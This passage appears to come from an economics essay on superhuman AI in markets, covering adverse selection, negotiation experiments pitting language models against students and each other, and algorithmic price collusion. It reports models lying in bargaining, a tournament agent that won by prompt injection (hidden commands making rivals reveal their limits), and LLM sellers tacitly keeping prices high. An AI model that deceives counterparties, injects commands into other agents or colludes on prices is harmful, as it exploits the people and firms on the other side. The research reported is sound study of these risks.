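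The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions like this every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 of the exchange's largest shares with shares in South Korea. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to traders who were faster or better informed, and trading costs rose. In the less heavily traded shares, savings elsewhere cancelled out the increase. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) uses Hong Kong for comparison and reports that spreads fell. The Korean comparison seems more convincing, because Taiwan and South Korea responded to the pandemic in similar ways and Citadel Securities is a market maker with a stake in the answer. But the pandemic began just as Taiwan switched, so neither result is certain.

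Trading volume also rose in Taiwan. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, which helps explain why few of them have adopted auctions.

Some exchanges have instead added a speed bump, a short delay before they process certain orders. The results depend on which orders can skip the delay. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began imposing a delay of 1 to 3 thousandths of a second on orders that accepted a posted price, while fast market makers could still cancel their offers immediately. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) finds that these market makers watched other exchanges during the delay and withdrew offers that were about to lose money. They profited at the expense of other market makers, and overall market quality declined. But on the betting exchange Betfair, *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* finds that longer delays narrowed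 spreads and increased trading. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### Why a known expert gets worse prices

Sniping uses news that all the fast firms can see. A superhuman AI might also work out things that nobody else knows. Market makers have long had to protect themselves from traders with private knowledge because of adverse selection, which means that the people most eager to accept an offer are often those who know it is a mistake.

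*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how this alone creates a spread, even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit. In the paper's example, a share is equally likely to be worth 1 or 11 dollars. A fraction *a* of traders are insiders who know its value. The others are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons of their own, and the market maker cannot tell which traders are insiders.

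The next trader buys with probability (1 + *a*)/2 if the share is worth 11, and (1 − *a*)/2 if it is worth 1. When someone buys, the share is therefore worth 6 + 5*a* on average, and the market maker has to charge that much to break even. By the same reasoning, it pays 6 − 5*a* when someone sells.

| Insiders among traders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Insider's gain per trade |
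|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.05 | 5.95 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 6.50 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 11.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An AI that everyone knew to be always right, and that traded under its own name, would face the prices in the last row. To profit, it would have to hide among other traders, for example by using several brokers, which requires no false statement. But its trades would still gradually reveal what it knows, because the market maker raises its prices after each purchase. If one trader in ten is an insider, the market maker becomes 95 percent sure of the true value after about 150 trades on average, of which insiders make about 15. If one trader in five is an insider, this takes only about 40 trades. This limits what the AI can earn from each discovery, but it doesn't limit the number of discoveries the AI can make.

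Fear of insiders can also stop trade altogether. Ordinary traders may stop trading when prices get too bad, which leaves the market maker with nobody to recover its losses from. In a version of the example where ordinary traders are sensitive to price, no selling price lets the market maker break even if the share has a 30 percent chance of being worth 11 and 30 percent of traders are insiders. A famous superhuman trader might have the same effect, and both sides would lose the gains from trades that had nothing to do with its knowledge.

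### A bet that nobody should accept

When a trade is purely a bet, the less informed side should refuse it. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example in which two people consider betting a dollar. There are five possible cases, and each person has only partial information about which one is true.

| Case | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | Ann knows it is | Bob knows it is |
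|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true case is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which gives him the same chance. If each considers only their own information, they both accept.

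But Bob would refuse in case 1, because he would know he was likely to lose. So if Ann knew that the case was 1 or 2, and Bob accepted, she could infer that it was 2, which is bad for her, and she would refuse. Bob can work this out, so when he knows that it is 2 or 3 and Ann accepts, he can infer that it is 3, where his chance is only even. Ann can reason the same way from the other end of the table and find that her chance is even too. If they dislike risk at all, neither bets.

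The general result, called the no-trade theorem, applies to traders who dislike risk, agree about how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade that would benefit them all. Private information they receive afterward cannot lead them to trade if everyone knows that everyone wants the trade, knows that everyone knows this, and so on. This is because traders treat the other side's willingness to trade as evidence that the trade is bad for them.

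The theorem gives people a defence that requires no expertise. In the earlier example of farmland above lithium, an owner who knew that the AI bid only on such parcels would not sell hers for 100,000 dollars, even if she had never heard of lithium. But the theorem does not imply that someone should refuse when she has another reason to trade. A person who has to sell her house before moving abroad may do best to accept a superhuman buyer's offer, even if she knows it is probably low.

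### Taiwan's individual investors

People do keep trading against better-informed opponents. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, analysed the complete trading records of every investor in Taiwan. Trading reduced individual investors' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year as a group. Their losses were equivalent to 2.2 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or 2.8 percent of all personal income. Institutions such as investment funds gained 1.5 percentage points a year. (The individuals' losses include commissions and taxes, so other traders received only part of the money.)

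Sniping did not cause these losses, since Taiwan's exchange was already matching orders in batches. Even if sniping had taken half a basis point per trade, an investor would have had to trade her entire portfolio more than 700 times to lose 3.8 percent. Nearly all the trading losses came from aggressive orders, in which investors accept a price close to what the other side is asking instead of waiting for a better one. The individuals therefore lost far more by being eager to trade than they could have lost by being a few millionths of a second slower.

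*Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem* (Lubensky and Smith, 2014) offers a rational explanation for such trading. In its model, people trade to find out whether they are skilled, and those who are not drop out. That might explain why beginners lose money, but 2.2 percent of a country's output seems a lot to lose just to learn whether one is skilled. A simpler explanation is that many people overestimate how much they know. If so, a superhuman AI's reputation would protect only those who took it seriously, and it would protect no one if the AI traded anonymously.

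### What a private negotiation lacks

Machines take only half a basis point from people thousands of times slower than they are, which is reassuring, but the share market protects the slow side in ways that most negotiations do not. One share in a company is the same as any other, so an investor does not have to judge its quality or read a contract. She can see what others are paying, and rival market makers compete to offer her the best price without knowing the most she would pay.

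Some of this protection comes from a legal rule that bars American exchanges from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed abolishing that rule, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that repeal is likely in early 2027.

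In currency contracts, where prices are private, companies can pay very different amounts for much the same service. Companies that expect to pay or receive foreign money often ask a bank to fix the exchange rate in advance, and many negotiate with one bank at a time. *Discriminatory Pricing of Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (Hau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) used regulators' data to compare what companies paid. A quarter of them paid less than 0.02 percent of the contract's value, while a tenth paid at least 0.5 percent. On a million-dollar contract, the difference is at least 4,800 dollars. The higher figure is about a hundred times what sniping costs investors in London, and the dealers who charged it were ordinary banks with no superhuman abilities.

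Hau and colleagues found that less sophisticated companies paid more when they negotiated with a single dealer, but not when they used electronic platforms to request prices from several dealers at once. This remedy works only if the contract is standard enough for several dealers to quote on the same terms. A family selling its land, or a firm buying software designed around its own records, would find it much harder to collect comparable offers.

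## How large is the bargaining advantage of AI in experiments?

Regulators' data include what each company paid for a currency contract, but only the company knows the most it would have paid, so nobody can say what share of the surplus the bank took. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting up the trade themselves and privately giving each negotiator a reservation price. These prices determine the surplus, so the experimenters can calculate each side's share from the final deal.

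### Business students against GPT-5

The most direct comparison of people and AI comes from PieArena, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of business-school cases. Students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school negotiated with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Each side knew only its own limits, and the two could exchange messages for up to six rounds.

In the first exercise, held during the final lecture, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Of the 89 completed sessions, 92 percent ended in a deal. The main analysis uses 68 sessions in which students and GPT-5 opened equally often. Students took 39.7 percent of the surplus on average (95 percent confidence interval 35.5 to 44.2), and GPT-5 took 60.3 percent. At that split, GPT-5 would have bought the 60-to-100-dollar bicycle for about 76 dollars.

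In half of these sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that kept notes on what the other side seemed to want and set a goal for each round. Its share was slightly higher with the software, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The second exercise was a take-home assignment to negotiate a job offer with several terms. Students were randomly assigned to play the recruiter or the candidate, and GPT-5 always had the extra software. In the 40 sessions of the main analysis, students took 53.8 percent. The confidence interval runs from 44.5 to 62.9, so the true average could be an even split or a modest advantage for either side.

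It is hard to tell why GPT-5 did better in the price exercise than in the second one. The students' instructors had coached them on multi-issue negotiation just before the second exercise, and people may also do better when a deal has several terms. GPT-5 was also always the buyer in the price exercise, so some of its 60 percent may come from that role.

Most customers would probably do worse than these students. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. But these students were bargaining for course credit, feedback and a chance to win money in a lottery, and some might have tried harder to sell a real house.

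Zhu and colleagues also measured how much surplus negotiators create. In another job-offer case, pairs of students reached deals worth 87 percent of the largest possible surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 percent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent. If negotiating with a model like GPT-5 raised the total from 87 to 96, a person could accept 46 percent of the larger surplus and still do as well as with half of the smaller one.

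### Does lying pay?

The models in PieArena were free to lie, and they lied more often when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23 percent in negotiations over several issues and 50 percent in those over price alone. For a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 6 to 47 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who have only price to argue about rely on stories about costs, deadlines and rival offers, which nobody can check. The researchers used another AI model to identify the lies and compared its judgments with people's.

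When the models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents took more of the surplus, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. This correlation may not be causal, because an aggressive model might both lie more and bargain harder. Even if the lies caused the whole effect, it is small next to the 20 points that separated GPT-5 from the students. Grok-4 negotiated competitively with a lie rate of 11 percent. A ban on lying would therefore probably reduce a capable negotiator's share only slightly.

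In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators also lied, inventing an outside option 3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4.1-nano and 7 percent for o4-mini. Some of the models, when selling, revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. The human negotiators consistently settled halfway between the two reservation prices.

### Other trials with people

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, recruited 216 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. Someone who valued blue chips at 20 cents could gain by selling them to someone who valued them at 90. The players made nine proposals in all, and each could receive their gain in cash.

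The researchers then ran the same games with two language models and with a program built for the task. The program estimated how much the other players valued their chips from the trades they accepted and refused. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. The program built for the task achieved between 74 and 80 percent across all versions.

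People played only with people and AI only with AI, so these figures don't measure how a person and an AI would split a gain. They show that calculation can raise the total substantially, even in a program that cannot hold a conversation. GPT-4o matched people's results by making cautious offers that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. A tougher opponent could have exploited this habit.

Other trials with people have so far added little evidence about how the gains are split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes one in which people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The AI suppliers behaved much as human suppliers do, but they performed reliably only when their instructions included a minimum profit.

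### Four markets for the same belongings

In many future sales, both sides may leave the haggling to AI. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco told Claude, in interviews of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each got an AI agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

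Three other markets ran in parallel, with the same people and belongings but no actual exchange. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. This let Anthropic compare the prices the two models got for the same item.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that Opus may have found more eager trading partners, in which case the price differences overstate its skill at haggling.

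The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, a real preference for Opus could have gone undetected. But they had seen their results from all four markets before they answered, which an ordinary customer could not do.

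Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. This made no significant difference to whether their goods sold or to what they paid as buyers. They sold their goods for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from asking prices they had set about $26 higher.

### Strong models against weak ones

We cannot calculate surplus shares from the prices in Project Deal because nobody knows exactly what the employees would have accepted. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) set the reservation prices in 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, was the best negotiator as both buyer and seller. The last column of the table applies the same split to the 60-to-100-dollar bicycle.

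| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's surplus share | Price of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 95.36 |
| o3 | o3 | 32.3% | 87.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | 80.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 61.8% | 75.28 |

When selling, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than they did. Because buyers gave in at different points, they paid different prices, which Bergemann and colleagues describe as price discrimination through haggling. They also mention earlier programs, trained on records of haggling on eBay, that did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

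Despite selling this way, o3 had the highest rate of completed deals as both buyer and seller. The worst buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, took only 24 percent of the surplus on average, and closed the fewest deals.

For 200 of the 600 items, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so any deal would have harmed at least one side. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell in 11.5 percent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent, nearly always at a loss. Such deals were very rare when other models were the buyer. A strong negotiator can therefore get a weak one to accept a deal worse than its outside option, even when the weak one has explicit instructions never to do so.

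Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of capability in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which reports more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The models divided items, negotiated treaties or agreed on a shared budget. More capable models created more joint surplus and also took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. The effect was weaker in the treaty game. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results.

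### Patience, vendors and round numbers

Liang and Xu seem to reach a different conclusion. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was strong or weak. The instructions gave both agents each side's discount factor. Liang and Xu calculate that these discount factors account for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, and the models' capability for only 8 percent.

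The discount factors had a large effect. Buyers took 71 percent of the surplus on average when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40 percent when the discount factors were reversed. Rubinstein's model predicts a difference in this direction, but the theory for this game gives shares of about 91 and 13 percent. All nine models settled closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

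The figure of 90 percent is easy to misread, for three reasons:

- The factors in the calculation account for only 15 percent of all the variation in buyers' shares. The 90 percent is a share of that 15.
- The calculation covers only negotiations in which a model faced a copy of itself. Neither side was more capable than the other, so an advantage from capability could not appear.
- Liang and Xu varied patience enormously. A negotiator with a discount factor of 0.4 would rather have 41 cents now than a dollar in the next round.

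When paired with GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same company, GPT-5.2 took 65 percent of the surplus as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer. As a seller, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did. Its average across the two roles was about 58 percent, close to what GPT-5 took from the business students.

Capability predicts much less when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu had three leading models bargain with each other as both buyer and seller. Averaged over the two roles, Gemini 3 Pro took about 57 percent of the surplus, GPT-5.2 about 49 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 44. Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer but kept only 27 percent as a seller, because it tended to ask for little more than its costs. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got 91 percent. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming between 82 and 92 percent. The differences between companies persisted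 when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language cannot be the main cause.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found that GPT-4.1 mini was a much worse negotiator than GPT-4.1, although the two models have close scores on general tests. The first offer also strongly influenced the final price, and models often opened with the same round number whatever the goods had cost them. Suppose two sellers with costs of 20 and 40 both open at 50, and a buyer who would pay 70 accepts. The first seller gets 60 percent of the surplus and the second only 33 percent, although they bargained in the same way.

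The experiments therefore disagree less than their main findings suggest. When one company's models differ widely in capability, the stronger one takes more as both buyer and seller. The leading models of different companies differ little in general ability, and habits such as asking for too little can outweigh those differences. These habits are mistakes that cost the model's owner money, and a much more capable system working for profit should make fewer of them. Their effect today is thus weak evidence that capability will matter little later.

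An owner that is impatient because it has other profitable uses for its money can instruct its AI agent to bargain more patiently than the owner would. In an experiment where delay reduced the owner's gains by 30 percent a round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when they were told the loss was only 10 percent. The other side was also given the 10 percent figure as a fact. An AI that makes no false statements could not present this figure as its owner's true loss from delay, but it could truthfully say that it had orders to bargain patiently.

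### How much the instructions matter

In Project Deal, orders to bargain hard had no clear effect, but a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows that better instructions can matter a great deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents, which then played about 120,000 negotiations against each other. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in their results came from the instructions. The competitors had several days to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's employees in Project Deal made a few remarks in an interview.

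Friendly, sympathetic agents closed more deals but took less in each one, while dominant agents took more per deal. The agent with the best overall score prepared thoroughly for each negotiation, working out its priorities, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted. It ranked above 93 percent of agents for the value it took, and above 97 percent for how satisfied its opponents were. As in Project Deal, the losing side's satisfaction did not reliably show how much it had lost.

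The agent that took the most value used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal what it would accept, then pushed back on any offer worse than that. The rules of formally fair exchange do not clearly forbid this, because a command is not a false statement, but laws against computer misuse might. Prompt injection works only on software, so a person who sends an AI to bargain for her takes on a new risk.

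Vaccaro and colleagues had also begun testing the agents on people. By the time of their report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, too few to rank the agents.

### Would an AI of one's own close the gap?

A buyer facing a seller with a superhuman AI negotiator could ask an AI to negotiate for her. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that AI agents could give ordinary people the kind of help the wealthy get from lawyers, brokers and assistants. But online platforms can often keep such agents out. Many ban automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over such access. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms.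 Without such a rule, a seller with a superhuman negotiator could refuse to deal with the buyer's AI.

If the bicycle buyer can use an agent, its quality matters. In the tournament, a buyer facing an o3 seller got 12 percent of the surplus with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 percent with o3. The better agent would save her about 8 dollars on the bicycle. The o3 seller still kept two thirds of the surplus against the o3 buyer. The seller always named the first price, and o3 made unusually good use of that. So giving both sides equally capable agents removes the advantage of capability but leaves any advantage that comes from the seller's role, patience or information.

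Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, estimate how much money people lose by using a weaker agent. They had DeepSeek-R1 haggle over cars, electronics and houses with three older or smaller models. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weak sellers received prices 7 to 14 percent lower, and weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more. The buyers' loss is a small share of the price, most of which covers the cost of the goods, but it is much larger relative to the discount from the list price. DeepSeek-R1 got a discount of 6.1 percent from a copy of itself, while GPT-3.5 got 3.0 percent.

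Some weak agents harmed their owners more than that. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases. Several models revealed their budget to the seller, although they had been instructed not to, and the seller then asked for that amount. Some paid more than the list price. Buyers with large budgets also got smaller discounts, because their agents tended to accept any price within the budget. Until agents improve, owners might benefit from giving them a budget lower than the true one.

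One remedy would be for a government or charity to give everyone a decent free agent. The agent need not be very capable if the aim is only to stop people from agreeing to deals that leave them worse off. Liang and Xu found that 19 percent of negotiations between the weakest models produced a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 percent between mid-range models and none between the best. Most of the errors came from bad arithmetic about what the goods would earn. Liang and Xu recommend that firms add software that checks the profit before an agent may sign, and a free agent could include a similar check. This would be harder to do for a household, which may not know in dollars what a purchase is worth to it.

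Protecting the buyer's share of the surplus is harder, because the free agent would have to improve as fast as the sellers' agents. But a cheap model can improve with training. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models on negotiations by a stronger one, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but reversed some of the gains in share.

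Another remedy would be to require any company that negotiates with a superhuman AI to offer its customers an equally capable one. Customers would then have to trust an agent supplied by their opponent. An independent developer's agent would avoid that conflict of interest, but if only one company had a superhuman system, no independent agent could match it. Even an equally capable agent would be at a disadvantage without access to the company's data on costs, earlier customers and future products.

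### What the experiments leave out

The experimenters told each negotiator exactly what a deal was worth to them. This protected people from misjudging what they were buying, as they may outside the laboratory. It also meant the AI gained nothing from skills such as estimating a buyer's reservation price from her past purchases. The AI could not draft unusual contract terms, make the other side dependent on it, or change the buyer's alternatives by dealing with someone else. If these methods work, the experiments understate what a very capable seller could take.

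Short negotiations also limit the value of patience. The students and GPT-5 had six rounds, and Liang and Xu's agents had ten. An AI with no deadline could repeat its offer for weeks, while a person would have to decide whether the remaining difference was worth more time. A short time limit could also help whoever makes the last offer, since the other side must accept it or get nothing.

The stakes were small too. The median price in Project Deal was 12 dollars, and players in the chip game earned about 12 dollars on average, including a fixed payment for taking part. People selling a house would prepare more carefully and might hire an expert. But someone selling a house can also afford to buy far more computing power for their AI than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls can.

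Models stronger than any in these experiments now exist. GPT-5's 60 percent share is therefore a poor estimate of what the best current model would take from the same students, and an even worse estimate of what a superhuman system would take. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models would take a larger share, but their models bargained only with each other. To estimate how fast the share rises with capability, researchers would need to repeat the price exercise with a series of increasingly capable models, each bargaining with people as both buyer and seller.

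## Does competition among AI sellers return the surplus to buyers?

Most experiments with AI negotiators pair one buyer with one seller. A buyer who can go to a second seller may not need to negotiate at all. Suppose a shop and a dealer have identical bicycles, each would accept as little as 60 dollars, and the buyer would pay up to 100. If the shop asks 98, the dealer can win the sale by asking 97. The shop can then ask 96, and so on down to 60, below which neither would sell. The buyer keeps the whole surplus of 40 dollars. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

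Bargaining skill earns the AI shop nothing while the dealer asks 60 for the bicycle. The shop may know that the buyer would pay 100, but it can't charge her that much. Its patience doesn't help because she has no reason to wait, and if it commits never to sell below 98, it loses the sale. The dealer doesn't need any bargaining skill, since a vending machine that sold the bicycle for 60 would protect her just as well as a second superhuman negotiator would.

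A seller with lower costs than its competitor keeps only the difference between the two costs. If the AI shop can supply the bicycle for 45 dollars and the dealer still needs 60, the shop sells at just under 60 and gains about 15, which is 27 percent of a surplus that has grown to 55. The buyer still gains about 40.

### Search costs and different goods

Bertrand's result requires buyers to see both prices for free. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond showed that even a tiny cost of checking each further price can bring back the monopoly price. Say every seller charges 60, and getting another quote costs a buyer a dollar's worth of time. A seller can then raise its price to 60.90, because a buyer who is already there would have to spend a dollar to save 90 cents. Once the other sellers do the same, each can go to 61.80, and this continues until the price reaches the monopoly level of 100.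 If a quote cost one cent, the price would still end up at 100, and adding more sellers would not lower it.

The argument fails if buyers collect two quotes before considering either, because a seller can then win the sale with a slightly lower price. If every buyer used a simple program that always got quotes from two sellers, even when the quotes were likely to be the same, the price would fall back to 60.

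Goods also differ, and some buyers will pay extra for the one they prefer. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculates prices in a standard model of such a market, where each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing sellers charge 1.47, while a monopolist owning both products would charge 1.93. With four products, competing sellers charge 1.33 and a monopolist would charge 2.05. Competition removes about half of the monopolist's margin with two sellers and about two thirds with four. An AI that designs a different package for every customer makes its offers harder to replace, so competition would remove less of its margin.

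### Buyers who consider only one seller

Some buyers never look at a second seller, out of habit or because they don't know of one. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) studies two sellers of the same good who face both these captive buyers and others who choose the cheaper offer.

Suppose a quarter of bicycle buyers are captive to the shop, a quarter are captive to the dealer, and half compare prices. If the sellers can't tell who is who, a high price earns more from captives but loses the buyers who compare. In equilibrium both sellers vary their prices unpredictably between 73 and 100 dollars. If they can tell, they charge captives 100 and compete for everyone else. Tekdir's formulas give these averages:

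| | Captive buyers pay | Comparing buyers pay | Sellers' gain per bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot tell buyers apart | 82 | 78 | 20 |
| Sellers can tell buyers apart | 100 | 60 | 20 |

In this example, better data doesn't increase the sellers' total gain. Each captive buyer pays 18 dollars more, and each buyer who compares sellers pays 18 dollars less. If 40 percent of buyers are captive to the shop and 20 percent to the dealer, better data even reduces the sellers' average gain per bicycle, from 28 dollars to 24, because the shop no longer gives up competing for buyers who compare in order to charge its captives more.

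The result is worse for buyers if they buy less at high prices, as they do with most goods. In Tekdir's example of such a market, half the buyers are captive. Separating them from the other buyers leaves sellers' profit unchanged but reduces buyers' total surplus by 13 percent.

An AI that recognises captive buyers can therefore take everything from them while competing fiercely for everybody else. Average prices would not reveal this.

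### High prices without an agreement

Sellers who meet in the same market every day might not undercut each other, even if their goods are identical and every buyer compares prices. If the shop and the dealer both charge 98 dollars and split the customers equally, each gains 19 dollars averaged over all customers. By charging slightly less, the shop could take every customer and gain almost 38, but only until the dealer responded. If the price then fell to 60 permanently, the shop would gain nothing more. If δ is the discount factor from one price change to the next, staying at 98 is worth 19 / (1 − δ), which is more than 38 when δ is above 0.5. For ten equal sellers, the threshold is 0.9.

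When sellers' software notices a price cut within a minute, undercutting gains only a minute's extra sales. Speed and patience therefore help keep prices high in repeated Bertrand competition, though they earn sellers nothing in a single round. Sellers can keep prices high this way without lying, making an agreement or breaking one, so the rules of formally fair exchange allow it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the least patient seller has the most to gain by undercutting.

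This theory shows that high prices can last, but not that pricing software will learn to charge them. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, an older technique that tries prices at random and gradually estimates how much profit each one eventually brings. Two such programs competed in a simulated market without being told to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make over ordinary competition. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

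Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. According to their 2020 working paper, where two stations competed, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did. The rise began about a year after both adopted it, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The evidence is still indirect because nobody examined the software itself.

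Language models reach prices above the competitive level much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw all past prices and their own sales, and could leave notes for themselves but not communicate with each other. Their instructions either stressed long-run profit or mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Across 21 runs with each set of instructions, the agents priced above the competitive level in both cases, and those told to focus on long-run profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

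Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. When they reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The latest version of their paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

### Replications and failures

Real sellers would probably use models from several companies. Lee tested four cheap models in markets with four sellers, running 11 combinations 20 times each. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 percent with DeepSeek's model. They captured none with GPT-5 nano, because its prices drifted so high that buyers stayed away.

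Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Only markets with one seller per model had significantly less collusion than the average single-model market. Gemini usually opened with the highest price, and Claude and DeepSeek then priced a few cents below it and earned more. A seller may therefore profit from high prices without ever having raised them.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in a harder test, where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up pricing near cost. Language models that saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round kept prices well above cost. When the models saw only summaries of their own results and set a new pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, they competed prices down to nearly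 the minimum. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference.

In another run, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after each sale and lowered it after each failure to sell. The model began copying the program's price in the third round. The two then split the customers, so the program counted every round as a success and kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum in round 21. A conventional program that stayed slightly below the language model's price took 71 percent of the profit and eventually brought both prices down. A superhuman seller would presumably recognise both kinds of rival and raise its price first only against those that would follow.

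### The legal position

Coordinated pricing generally breaks competition law only if sellers have agreed to it, so American authorities have concentrated on software that rivals share. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords gave the company private data and used its software to avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would admit no wrongdoing but would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents among landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry, if sellers use them as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

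These measures don't clearly cover two sellers whose separate AI systems only watch each other's public prices. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "The model did it" is not compliance. But a court would have to find an agreement between the sellers, and an investigator who read the instructions in these experiments would find only an order to maximise profit.

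### Can shopping agents restore competition?

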